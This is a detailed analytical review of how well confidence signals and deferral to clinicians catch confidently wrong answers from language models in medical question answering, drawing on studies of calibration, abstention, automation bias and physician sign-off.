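Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best models (DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1) scored between 48% and 52%. Several others did no better than guessing, which would score under 20%.

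To measure the overconfidence described earlier, the researchers asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days to vary the wording without changing the medical content. They also looked closely at 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was right at most four times out of 15 on eight of these, and at least 11 times on nine others. The researchers call the results on those eight confidently incorrect, but the label doesn't require the same wrong answer each time, so the model's answers to some of those questions might still have disagreed with one another.

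The researchers wrote the questions to make models fail, and accept that clinicians are unlikely to see them in practice. They tested models from 2024 or early 2025, and leave open whether newer reasoning models can overcome the effect. So the scores are evidence that the failure happens, but a clinic can't use them to estimate how often it will happen.

If a model makes a mistake in its reasoning, the probability of its final answer may show little sign of it. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues tested this idea in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (2025), using about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subject categories. They measured the model's uncertainty by its token entropy, which is how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens when it answers. A separate language model judged how much reasoning each question needed. The table gives AUROC for telling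 right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Health questions | All subjects, little reasoning | All subjects, much reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The signal was worse for all four models on questions that needed a lot of reasoning. It dropped by 0.05 to 0.10, so reasoning errors are harder to detect but not a wholly separate class. The difference between the small and large Qwen models was at least as big, which fits the expectation that better models have more informative signals.

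These errors can arise in a third way, when the question lacks a fact that the answer depends on and the model answers anyway. In the study of inflexible reasoning, 53% of the questions included the option to seek more information. In some of them, the stem made a familiar diagnosis or treatment look plausible, but the right choice was to wait until the missing fact was known. The earlier GPT-4o answer about bleeding is an example of this failure.

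The question may also contain false information. Suppose a referral note wrongly lists a patient as having no drug allergies, and the model recommends penicillin. That may be right given the note but dangerous for the actual patient, whether or not it counts as the model's error. No confidence signal computed from the model could reveal the mistake, because the model receives the same text as it would for a patient with no allergies. Its answers, probabilities and internal state would all be the same.

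### No sign, or no sign yet

Supporters of better signals can reply that researchers have looked for doubt in only some of the possible signals. The argument about q covers only agreement and answer probabilities, so it doesn't rule out a difference elsewhere in the model between a truth and a falsehood that the model repeats equally often.

Ma and colleagues found some evidence of such a difference. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every candidate token a raw score, called a logit. Converting the scores to probabilities keeps only the gaps between them. With two candidates, scores of 10 and 8 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 3 and 1. The lower pair might come from a topic that was rare in training, but the conversion loses that information. Ma and colleagues therefore use the raw scores to compute their signal, semantic energy.

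When all the sampled answers to a question agree, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Semantic energy had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67 on the same answers, so there was still a faint sign of error. But it ranked answers less well than GPT-3.5 Turbo's token probability did on the licensing exam, where more than a third of the errors still got through.

The errors that Simhi and colleagues found may be easier to expose, because the same model answers the same question correctly without the misleading lead-in. Asking the question in several ways might reveal disagreement that repeating one prompt would miss. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested could detect some errors that weren't confabulations. However, it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, and a clinic can't assume that future questions will resemble the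 ones used for training.

The critics' case is therefore strongest against signals based on agreement or answer probability, which cannot distinguish a truth from a falsehood that the model gives with the same probabilities. For learned falsehoods, results from other signals are so far weak but better than chance. A better signal from the model would not help the patient with the unrecorded allergy, and someone would have to check the note.

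## The case for judging the clinician and the model together

Under both earlier views, the test of deferral is how many wrong answers it fails to flag. Under the third, that number doesn't measure patient safety, because people still have to act on the answers.

In the invented example from earlier, deferral sent 200 of 1,000 answers to a clinician and released 30 wrong answers to patients. If the clinician gets all 200 right, patients receive only those 30 wrong answers. If the clinician gets 15% of them wrong, patients receive another 30, and counting only the confident errors leaves out half the total. Cutting the clinician's error rate from 15% to 10% would prevent ten wrong answers, about as many as a better deferral signal would prevent by catching a third of the confident errors.

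### Who reads an accepted answer

In some systems, an accepted answer goes straight to the person who asked. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India. When the bot can't answer a question, nurse-midwives vote on a reply. When it does answer, the reader is a health worker with several weeks of training, who may be unable to spot a mistake. A patient reading an answer at home is even less able to. In systems like these, nearly every confident error reaches the person who asked, and the third view changes only how we count the deferred questions.

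In other systems, a clinician reads every answer, and only low-confidence answers carry a warning. A confident error therefore looks the same as a confident correct answer. Whether it reaches the patient depends on how often clinicians catch errors without a warning, and automation bias makes them less likely to do so.

### When the model withholds its prediction

Simulations of deferral usually assume that a clinician who receives a deferred case decides exactly as they would without a model. The CoDoC results on medical images depend on this assumption. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested it with 259 clinicians from nine US states, most of them senior hospital doctors (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025).

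Their model used chest X-rays and hospital records to predict why a patient had acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. It was not a language model. The three possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient can have several of these conditions or none, so every case required three separate treatment decisions.

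Each clinician worked through nine written cases, drawn from a pool of 45 based on real patients. They did the first three without a model. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction, as a score from 0 to 100, and 134 to see a version that withheld some scores and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". Three of the six cases included at least one prediction that the second version withheld.

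The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which gave deferral a far better signal than any real system has. This let them study what clinicians do after deferral separately from how well a signal finds errors. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and only about 10% of the withheld predictions were right. The table shows decisions on those 28 predictions.

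| | No model | Predictions shown, mostly wrong | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions diagnosed that were absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Seeing the mostly wrong predictions lowered clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with having no model. Withholding them recovered five of those points, and the remaining seven-point deficit was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues tested each condition only against the no-model baseline, so they did not test whether the five-point recovery was significant.

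When the model withheld its prediction, unneeded treatments returned almost exactly to the baseline, but clinicians still missed more of the treatments that patients needed. They missed 42 out of every 100, compared with 31 with no model, a statistically significant increase. Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions missed about as many. In this illness, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

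One possible explanation is that clinicians took a withheld score to mean that the model had found nothing, although the researchers had tried to prevent this by making participants confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing. Another is that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily than the one without. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by two points among those who had. That suggests training might help, but those who had used one were also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small for a formal comparison.

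*OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) overstates the study's findings when it cites them as evidence that deferral "relocates error rather than removing it". Diagnostic accuracy, which Jabbour and colleagues had preregistered as their main outcome, returned to 62%, one point below the baseline. The rise in missed diagnoses was not significant. The cases without a model always came first, so tiredness or haste may explain part of the increase in missed treatments.

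It's also unclear how far the finding applies to medical question answering. Clinicians in this study saw one or two scores with the rest withheld, but a system that defers a whole question leaves no partial answer to anchor on. Jabbour and colleagues note that an earlier wildlife conservation study, where the model showed or withheld its whole output, found that deferral could reduce the harm from inaccurate predictions. Still, a hospital that estimates its error rate by simulation would be unwise to assume that its clinicians will handle deferred cases as well as ordinary ones.

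### When the wrong answer stays on the screen

A trial with a language model comes closer to the case of a clinician reading a confident error without a warning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. In mid-2025, they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. For each case, they could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation as well as their usual resources.

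In the trial protocol *Trust or Verify?*, half the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The cases came in random order so that participants wouldn't detect a pattern. Three physicians then scored each answer, without knowing which group it came from, on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

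The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). When judged only on whether the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

No group worked without ChatGPT, so the 14 points measure the gap between good advice and partly bad advice, and some of that gap may come from help the second group didn't get. To tell whether bad advice is worse than none, we need a baseline without AI advice, such as the one in Jabbour and colleagues' study, where mostly wrong predictions cut diagnostic accuracy by ten points. In an earlier study by the same team, systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging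 bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Adding explanations brought it to 63.9%, not a significant improvement.

The trial averages also cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the physicians with flawed advice did as well as the others on the three clean cases, they would have made the right first-choice diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). So physicians often reached the right diagnosis despite a wrong recommendation, as the third view predicts. But they would still have got 38% of the flawed cases wrong, compared with about 10% for physicians with error-free advice.

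Even the 62% may overstate how well clinicians catch errors they have read. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Some of the correct diagnoses in cases with flawed advice could have come from physicians who never read it.

Confident errors would also be much rarer in a clinic than in the trial, which planted errors in half the cases. In the earlier exam results for GPT-4o, 14 of 717 accepted answers were wrong, or about one in 51. A clinician who reads 50 good answers in a row has little reason to scrutinise the next one. The trial's registry entry, as reproduced by MedPath, lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives for speed among the factors that can make automation bias worse. But clinicians can examine a real patient and ask further questions, which they can't do with a written case.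 The trial shows that trained physicians don't reliably catch unflagged errors, but a clinic can't work out from it what share of such errors its own staff would catch.

### Whether no flag means "safe"

Deferral may make clinicians less likely to catch confidently wrong answers. If a system flags some answers as doubtful, a clinician can reasonably infer that the system detected no problem with the rest. Some designs make this explicit. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes a method that selects predictions for clinicians to act on while keeping the expected error rate within a chosen limit, such as 5%. A clinician who relies on that limit would check the selected predictions less closely. At a 5% error rate, this would save time on the roughly 95 of every 100 that are correct, but the clinician would be less likely to catch the other five than without the method.

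Researchers could test for such an effect directly by showing the same wrong answer to two groups of clinicians. One group would use a system that never flags anything, and the other a system that flags doubtful answers but hasn't flagged this one. If the second group accepted the wrong answer more often, the missing flag would be the cause.

Neither Jabbour and colleagues nor the ChatGPT-4o trial made this comparison, but Jabbour and colleagues' data allow an indirect one. Both of their groups saw the other 107 predictions, of which 91% were right. If clinicians in the deferral group had treated a visible score as one that had passed a check, they should have followed it more closely and been more accurate. Their treatment accuracy on these predictions was 83%, compared with 81% in the group that saw every prediction, and diagnostic accuracy was 86% in both. Any added trust was therefore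 small. But clinicians had only six cases to get used to the system, and might come to trust it more over months of use.

According to the main text, the system withheld every wrong prediction, but the 91% accuracy figure implies that about ten of the 107 visible predictions were wrong. These would be the closest match to confident errors in the study, because the system showed them to clinicians in the deferral group while withholding other predictions. The reported results combine them with the correct predictions, which leaves a gap in the evidence.

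The group behind the ChatGPT-4o trial later tested a visible confidence signal. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. As in the earlier trial, physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, but one group now also saw two cues. These were ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of the recommendation for that case, which was averaged across three language models from different families and shown with a coloured traffic light.

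Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that a display can reduce the overall damage from bad advice, but it doesn't show what happens when the display is wrong. The 7.6 points combine both cues and all six cases, so the benefit of a red light on one error could have masked the harm from a green light on another. A clinic would need to know how often physicians accepted a wrong recommendation shown with a green light, because that is how a confident error would appear.

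### Sign-off on every answer

A clinic could have a clinician approve every answer, so that no one would have to decide what a missing flag means. Vedadi and colleagues tested this approach with a version of AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations.

The system, called guardrailed AMIE, interviews a patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or treatment advice. A second AI agent checks each message for such advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, the system writes a structured clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This review can happen hours later, whereas a doctor must rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan Health, within 15 minutes.

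Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. In each one, guardrailed AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant conducted separate interviews under the same rules. The reviewing physicians did not know who had conducted each interview. After review, the right diagnosis was first on the list in 81.7% of guardrailed AMIE's cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A language model judged whether the diagnoses were correct, but independent physicians also preferred guardrailed AMIE's diagnoses. The comparison probably understates what the human groups can do, since they had no training in this unusual way of working.

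The reviewers' contribution matters more to a clinic worried about confident errors. They approved guardrailed AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. According to the independent physicians, the reviewers' edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in four scenarios, made it worse in 13 and left it unchanged in the other 43. Reviewers consistently corrected details the system had invented. But the leading diagnosis was still wrong after physician review in 11 of the 60 scenarios, and the independent physicians rated the reviewer's decision favourably in only half the scenarios.

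Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the usual standards for judging clinical notes may not suit long AI-written ones, so the ratings of the edits could be unreliable. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that a physician's sign-off removes the model's errors. Sign-off guarantees that a clinician sees each confident error, but the clinician still has to recognise it.

Sign-off also takes a lot of physician time. Reviewing a guardrailed AMIE case took about 60% as much physician time as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate studies, both of text consultations with actors. Reviewers also found the work mentally demanding, partly because the system's notes were much longer than the human ones.

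At the GPT-4o threshold described earlier, deferral would leave a clinician with only 28% of questions to review. Time saved on exam questions can't be compared directly with time saved in consultations, but a clinic that reviews every answer clearly gives up much of the time it hoped to save. Protecting the reviewer from automation bias could use up the rest. Strong and colleagues had participants answer each case before seeing the model's answer. If a clinic applied this rule to every case, its clinicians would do all the original work and use the model as a second opinion.

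## How often current models are wrong with high confidence

The seriousness of the gap in deferral depends first on how many confident errors current models make. Published figures give either the share of wrong answers that are confident (one minus error recall) or the share of confident answers that are wrong (selective risk).

Better training can reduce the share of answers that are confidently wrong while increasing the share of errors that are confident. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, 60 of them with confidence above the threshold. Training it on more medical text corrects 130 of the 140 errors below the threshold, because the model had lacked the facts. It corrects only 20 of the 60 confident errors, because the new text repeats many of the same falsehoods. Confident errors fall from 6% to 4% of all answers but rise from 30% to 80% of all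 errors.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 50 |
| Confident errors | 60 | 40 |
| Accepted answers | 700 | 900 |
| Share of wrong answers that are confident | 30% | 80% |
| Share of confident answers that are wrong | 8.6% | 4.4% |

Patients are better off with the newer model, but deferral catches only 20% of its errors, compared with 70% of the older model's. If the training had corrected doubtful and confident errors in the same proportion, 30% of wrong answers would still be confident.

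Supporters of deferral expect both shares to fall as models improve. Bentegeac and colleagues found broadly this pattern using token probability in models from 2024 and earlier. If critics are right about learned falsehoods, however, the share of wrong answers given with high confidence could stay the same or rise.

### Reading a calibration error as an error rate

Boie and colleagues tested more recent models in a study published in June 2026. They gave six commercial models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, drawn from MedMCQA, a public set of Indian medical exam questions. They used verbalized confidence as the signal.

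| Model | Wrong answers per 1,000 | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 114 | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 114 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 154 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 96 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 143 | 0.127 |

A more accurate model was not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 made the second-fewest errors but came fifth on calibration, because it was overconfident.

Like the underconfident model described earlier, an overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.10 and still make fewer than one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, contrary to Boie and colleagues' claim. Suppose a model rates 500 answers at 100% and gets them all right, and rates another 500 at 70% and gets half of them right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero for the first group and 20 points for the second, so ECE is 0.10. A 90% threshold sends all 250 errors to a clinician, so none is a confident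 error. Another model might rate all 1,000 answers at 95% and get 850 right. Its ECE is also 0.10, but the same threshold sends none of its 150 errors to a clinician.

GPT-5 could not have been confidently wrong on one in ten questions, whatever its ECE, because it was wrong on only 8.9% of them.

We can infer more about confident errors from averages like these if we know whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If Gemini 2.5's entire ECE came from overconfidence, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or 99.8%. At most 2% of its answers could then have had ratings below 90%. Since 9.6% of its answers were wrong, at least 7.6% of its answers would have been wrong with a rating of 90% or more, which is about four-fifths of its errors. This result depends heavily on the exact mean. If the mean was 98%, up to a fifth of the answers could have had ratings below 90%. Those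 could include every error, so the calculation would give no minimum for confident errors.

The assumption is doubtful because chance inflates ECE in small samples. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 might get 93 of 100 questions right in one specialty and 88 of 100 in another. Across many such specialties, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would average about 0.024. Boie and colleagues calculated ECE separately for each specialty and then averaged the results, so some of GPT-5's ECE of 0.063 may be due to chance.

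Chance also affects the comparison between specialties. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. These are the best and worst of 20 small samples, so the true difference is probably less than threefold. Boie and colleagues also suggest that preventive medicine may have more ambiguous answer keys. If so, some of the apparent overconfidence there comes from answers that were marked wrong but that a clinician might accept.

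The paper's main text supports the claim that several current models overstate their confidence, but it gives neither of the two shares because it doesn't count the wrong answers above any particular confidence rating.

### Right and wrong answers with similar confidence

Separate confidence averages for right and wrong answers would be more useful. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) gives them for 12 older models. The study used 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. Each model chose an answer and divided 100 points of confidence among the four options.

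In Omar and colleagues' study of 12 models, GPT-4o's confidence averaged 64% when it was right and 59% when it was wrong. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 71% and 67%. Four of the models, including GPT-3.5, were slightly more confident when wrong. Omar and colleagues call GPT-4o's gap of 5.4 points the largest, but their results table lists a gap of 5.9 for Llama-3-70B.

Both gaps are small compared with how much confidence varies between answers. GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of about 15 points, and if the scores followed a bell curve, a gap of 5.4 points would give an AUROC of about 0.60. This is good evidence that stated confidence poorly separates right answers from wrong ones.

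The evidence that wrong answers have high confidence is weaker. Omar and colleagues describe the models' confidence in wrong answers as generally high, with an average of 86% for Gemini. But GPT-4o was underconfident: it was right 74% of the time, while its confidence averaged 63%. If we again assume that confidence follows a bell curve, a threshold of 80% would accept about 7% of its wrong answers and 17% of its right ones. A clinic using that threshold would see few confident errors but would have to review most of the exam answers.

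The prompt may explain much of this. When Bentegeac and colleagues asked models, including GPT-4o, to rate their chosen answer instead of dividing points among the options, the ratings were almost always above 80. So at a threshold of 80%, the same model can make few or many confident errors, depending on how it is prompted for its confidence.

### Specialties and types of question

A single rate for all of medicine can also hide large differences between specialties. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from 11 specialties. Its main comparisons used semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers to each question with the options in a different order each time.

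The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got only about 51% of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions right, but it ranked its right answers above its wrong ones better than any other model. Some larger models made fewer errors but ranked their answers less well, which Testoni and Calixto interpret as overconfidence on their few remaining errors. The newer model in the invented example shows the same pattern. But each common specialty had only 145 questions, and a model that gets 85% of them right makes about 22 errors, so a few of those errors can change its AUROC considerably.

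Questions about procedures and operations were the hardest. Only OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra medical training, got more than 70% of them right, but it also had the worst calibration and discrimination on them. A clinic that chose it for its accuracy on procedures would therefore get the least help from confidence-based deferral on those questions.

In speech and language pathology, every model scored between 27% and 35%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, though some scored above 80% in most other specialties. Because models of every size scored this low, the questions or the answer key may be faulty. If so, confident "errors" in that specialty are weak evidence of how often models are confidently wrong.

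One part of the study comes close to counting confident errors. For questions in the six common specialties, Testoni and Calixto had three models list plausible options instead of giving a single answer. They designed the lists to include the right answer for 90% of questions. Llama-3.1-70B's lists averaged 1.08 options, so if no list was empty, at least 92% of them named just one. But 14.5% of the model's lists did not include the right answer. Even if every longer list missed it, at least 6.5% of questions got a single wrong option.

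If a one-option list counts as a confident answer, between 7% and 16% of Llama-3.1-70B's confident answers were wrong. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, did better, leaving the right answer off 6.2% of its lists. By the same reasoning, at most 8% of its confident answers were wrong. These error rates would be too high to release answers without review in most clinical uses, but they come from open models from 2024 and early 2025.

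### When a model is free to decline

All of these signals require the system to estimate how uncertain an answer is. A simpler design would let the model decline to answer and send those questions to a clinician.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) added an "abstain" option to questions from a US licensing exam and from AMBOSS, a medical education company. They also had GPT-4.1-mini create a second version of each question by deleting the fact that mattered most to the answer. A cautious model should abstain much more often on the second version.

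Most models rarely abstained, even when a question was missing a key fact. On the AMBOSS questions, Microsoft's phi-4 abstained on 1.4% of the complete questions and 3.9% of the incomplete ones. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the rates were 0.4% and 1.7%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 45% of the incomplete questions but also on 37% of the complete ones, so its abstentions would be of little use to a clinic.

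Human annotators checked a small sample of 49 incomplete questions and judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of them. The Qwen model abstained on five of those 38, or 13%. It also abstained on two questions that the annotators judged a clinician could have answered.

The prompt may have discouraged abstention, because it told the models that only one option was correct and asked them to try their best to select it. The four GPT models never abstained on any version of the AMBOSS questions, and one of them, GPT-4.1-nano, got only 21% right when asked to reason step by step, which is close to guessing. These results look like a technical fault, possibly in how the experiment read the GPT models' answers, so the lack of abstentions is poor evidence of overconfidence.

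Machcha and colleagues report that Qwen models abstained slightly less often in "thinking" mode, although reasoning before answering might be expected to help a model notice that a fact is missing. They note that this agrees with *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 benchmark of mixed subjects, which found that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. But the medical results vary by model. On AMBOSS questions with a missing fact, thinking mode cut abstention from 31% to 23% for Qwen3-14B and raised it from 11% to 20% for Qwen3-8B.

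*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right answer with an option to decline to answer, so every other option was wrong. It tested 17 models on two sets of exam questions and a set of difficult cases published by the American Medical Association's journals.

On those cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" over three wrong options about half the time. When the fourth option was "I don't know" instead, the model chose it 25% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. It chose "I need assistance" 20% of the time. The three wrong options were the same each time, so the wording of the fourth changed how often the model avoided an error.

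In another test, the models could choose "None of the Above" or "I don't know". GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" for fewer than 1% of questions in each of the three question sets. On average, the 17 models chose a wrong option for 52% to 71% of questions, depending on the set.

Guo and colleagues define a model's "humility deficit" as the gap between how often it finds the right answer when that answer is present and how often it declines when the answer is absent. They report that the deficit grows with model size. Part of this growth follows from how the deficit is calculated, because a tiny model that guesses at random scores about 25% on both tasks and has no deficit. Despite its high accuracy, the newer GPT-5.2 declined more often than GPT-4o on the published cases (about 50% against 30% for "None of the Above").

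Some of these wrong answers may also have been given with low confidence. Guo and colleagues did not record token probabilities, so a wrong choice with a probability of 0.40 counts the same as one with 0.99. A system that used the probabilities to decide when to defer might have sent many of these answers to a clinician. But if a clinic deferred only when GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know", it would release nearly all of the model's errors.

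### Questions about medical images

Some models give a confidence signal that contains almost no information. *Separating Capability from Confidence*, a September 2026 paper on medical image questions, reports results for two small models trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. After this training, MedGemma1.5-4B assigned a confidence of 1 to all 1,061 test questions, and Qwen3VL-2B did so for all but one. At any threshold, essentially every wrong answer was therefore a confident error, and the share of confident answers that were wrong was the model's error rate. A different training method produced only two confidence values, one at each end of the scale, so a clinic could not adjust how many answers it reviews by changing the threshold.

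Larger models have improved quickly on image questions. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) asked models to diagnose 50 cases from images. The best model, GPT-5, got 30% right, compared with 45% for radiology trainees. The test's developer, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University, has since produced a second version, which tests 16 models, including several from mid-2026, on 200 cases. Each model gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know".

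According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy. The main score also depends on confidence. A right answer adds points and a wrong answer subtracts them, in larger amounts when confidence is higher, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

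That score can't be converted into a number of confident errors. The maximum score averages ten points a case. A model could score about 760 with no confident errors by getting 76 cases right with full confidence and answering "I don't know" to the other 124. It could also get about the same score by answering every case with full confidence and getting 138 right and 62 wrong.

The Decoder reports that several leading commercial models made many highly confident misdiagnoses. Open-weight models and those with special medical training attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium to high confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising when to hand a case to a radiologist, although it did not have the highest accuracy or the highest main score. Confident errors therefore remain a problem in recent models, at least on hard image cases, but the size of the problem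 seems to vary by model. CRASH Lab has announced a full scientific paper with a breakdown of the errors.

### Counts that would settle the dispute

To settle this part of the dispute, researchers would have to publish counts of confident errors. For each model and confidence signal, they would choose a few thresholds in advance, such as 80%, 90% and 95%, and report how many answers cleared each one and how many of those were wrong. They would also report the total number of errors, so that readers could calculate both the share of confident answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that are confident. If the second share falls from one generation of models to the next, supporters of deferral can expect it to miss a smaller share of errors as models improve. If that share rises while accuracy improves, deferral will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

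Questions used to measure how often models are confidently wrong should be open-ended and resemble what patients and clinicians ask. Patients don't give the model four or five answers that include the right one, as a multiple-choice exam does. The questions should also be new, because a model trained on an exam's questions may be accurate and confident on them for reasons that won't carry over to a clinic.

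*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tests four models on the Spanish exam for specialist training. To address the problem of familiar questions, it reports results separately for older exams, which have circulated publicly for years, and for the 2025 exam, which candidates sat after all four models were released. It also checks the models' reasons against a physician's commentary to find right answers that rest on a wrong reason for rejecting another option. A count of confident errors would miss these answers, though a clinician who read the explanation could still learn something false. The paper measures calibration with mean confidence, ECE, the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) and AUROC, none of which is a count of confident errors at a fixed threshold.

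Such a study need not be very large. If about 13% of a model's errors are confident, as with GPT-4o on the US licensing exam when confidence is measured by token probability, roughly 175 wrong answers are enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points. A low selective risk takes more data to estimate. Estimating a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point requires about 3,000 accepted answers. Clinicians would have to grade answers to open-ended questions, which would probably be the main expense.

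Part of the count for multiple-choice questions may not need a new experiment. GPT-5 made about 178 errors on the 2,000 questions that Boie and colleagues used. If they release their data, as they have promised, anyone could count how many of those errors had a confidence rating of 90 or more.

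## Whether better signals and guarantees can catch confident errors

Supporters and critics of deferral disagree about whether better signals would catch most of the errors that current ones miss. Some researchers look beyond the answers for signs of error in the model's reasons, its internal state or retrieved documents. Others accept that every signal is imperfect and use labelled questions to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on selective risk.

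Adjusting the agreement score can catch some confident errors, but not those a model repeats in every answer. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, try to improve semantic entropy for cases where most of a model's answers share a mistake. Their method raises the entropy score when the groups of matching answers look unreliable, for instance because the largest group is small. In their non-medical example, a model names the capital of Australia as Sydney nine times and Canberra once. The adjustment raises the score from 0.55 to 0.62, above the cutoff of 0.58, so the system withholds the wrong answer. But the method multiplies the original score, so it cannot raise a score of zero. If all ten answers had been Sydney, the score would have been zero and the system would have released the mistake.

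### Eight answers that agree at once

Wang and colleagues studied unanimous answers in an existing medical question-answering system. The system samples eight answers from one model, each with its reasoning. If the answers differ, it retrieves documents on the disputed point and asks again, stopping when all eight agree or after eight rounds. The main model was Qwen3-8B, and the two others tested also had about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

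Because the system stops only when the answers agree or the rounds run out, final agreement barely predicts correctness. Its AUROC on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was 0.51. The speed of agreement was a better predictor. When all eight answers agreed in the first round, 13.4% of the answers were wrong, compared with 58.2% when agreement took until the fourth round. A clinic could therefore accept only answers that agreed in the first round.

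| Question set | Questions with immediate agreement | Wrong answers among these |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA, expert-level questions | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, this rule would accept 746 answers, 100 of them wrong. The published results imply that the system got about 22% of MedQA questions wrong, so a little over a third of its errors were unanimous from the start. The clinic would have to review 41% of the questions to catch the rest. On MedXpertQA, where the system did little better than guessing overall, immediate agreement was no reason to trust an answer.

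To separate the 100 wrong answers from the 646 right ones, Wang and colleagues added two checks.

The first check compares the reasons behind the eight answers. A fixed rule extracts the concluding sentences of each explanation, and a small language model estimates how strongly each conclusion implies each of the others. The method takes the lower of the two estimates for each pair and averages these over all 28 pairs. Wang and colleagues expected a model that has learned the correct answer to give the same reason each time, and a model that repeats a false answer to give a new reason each time.

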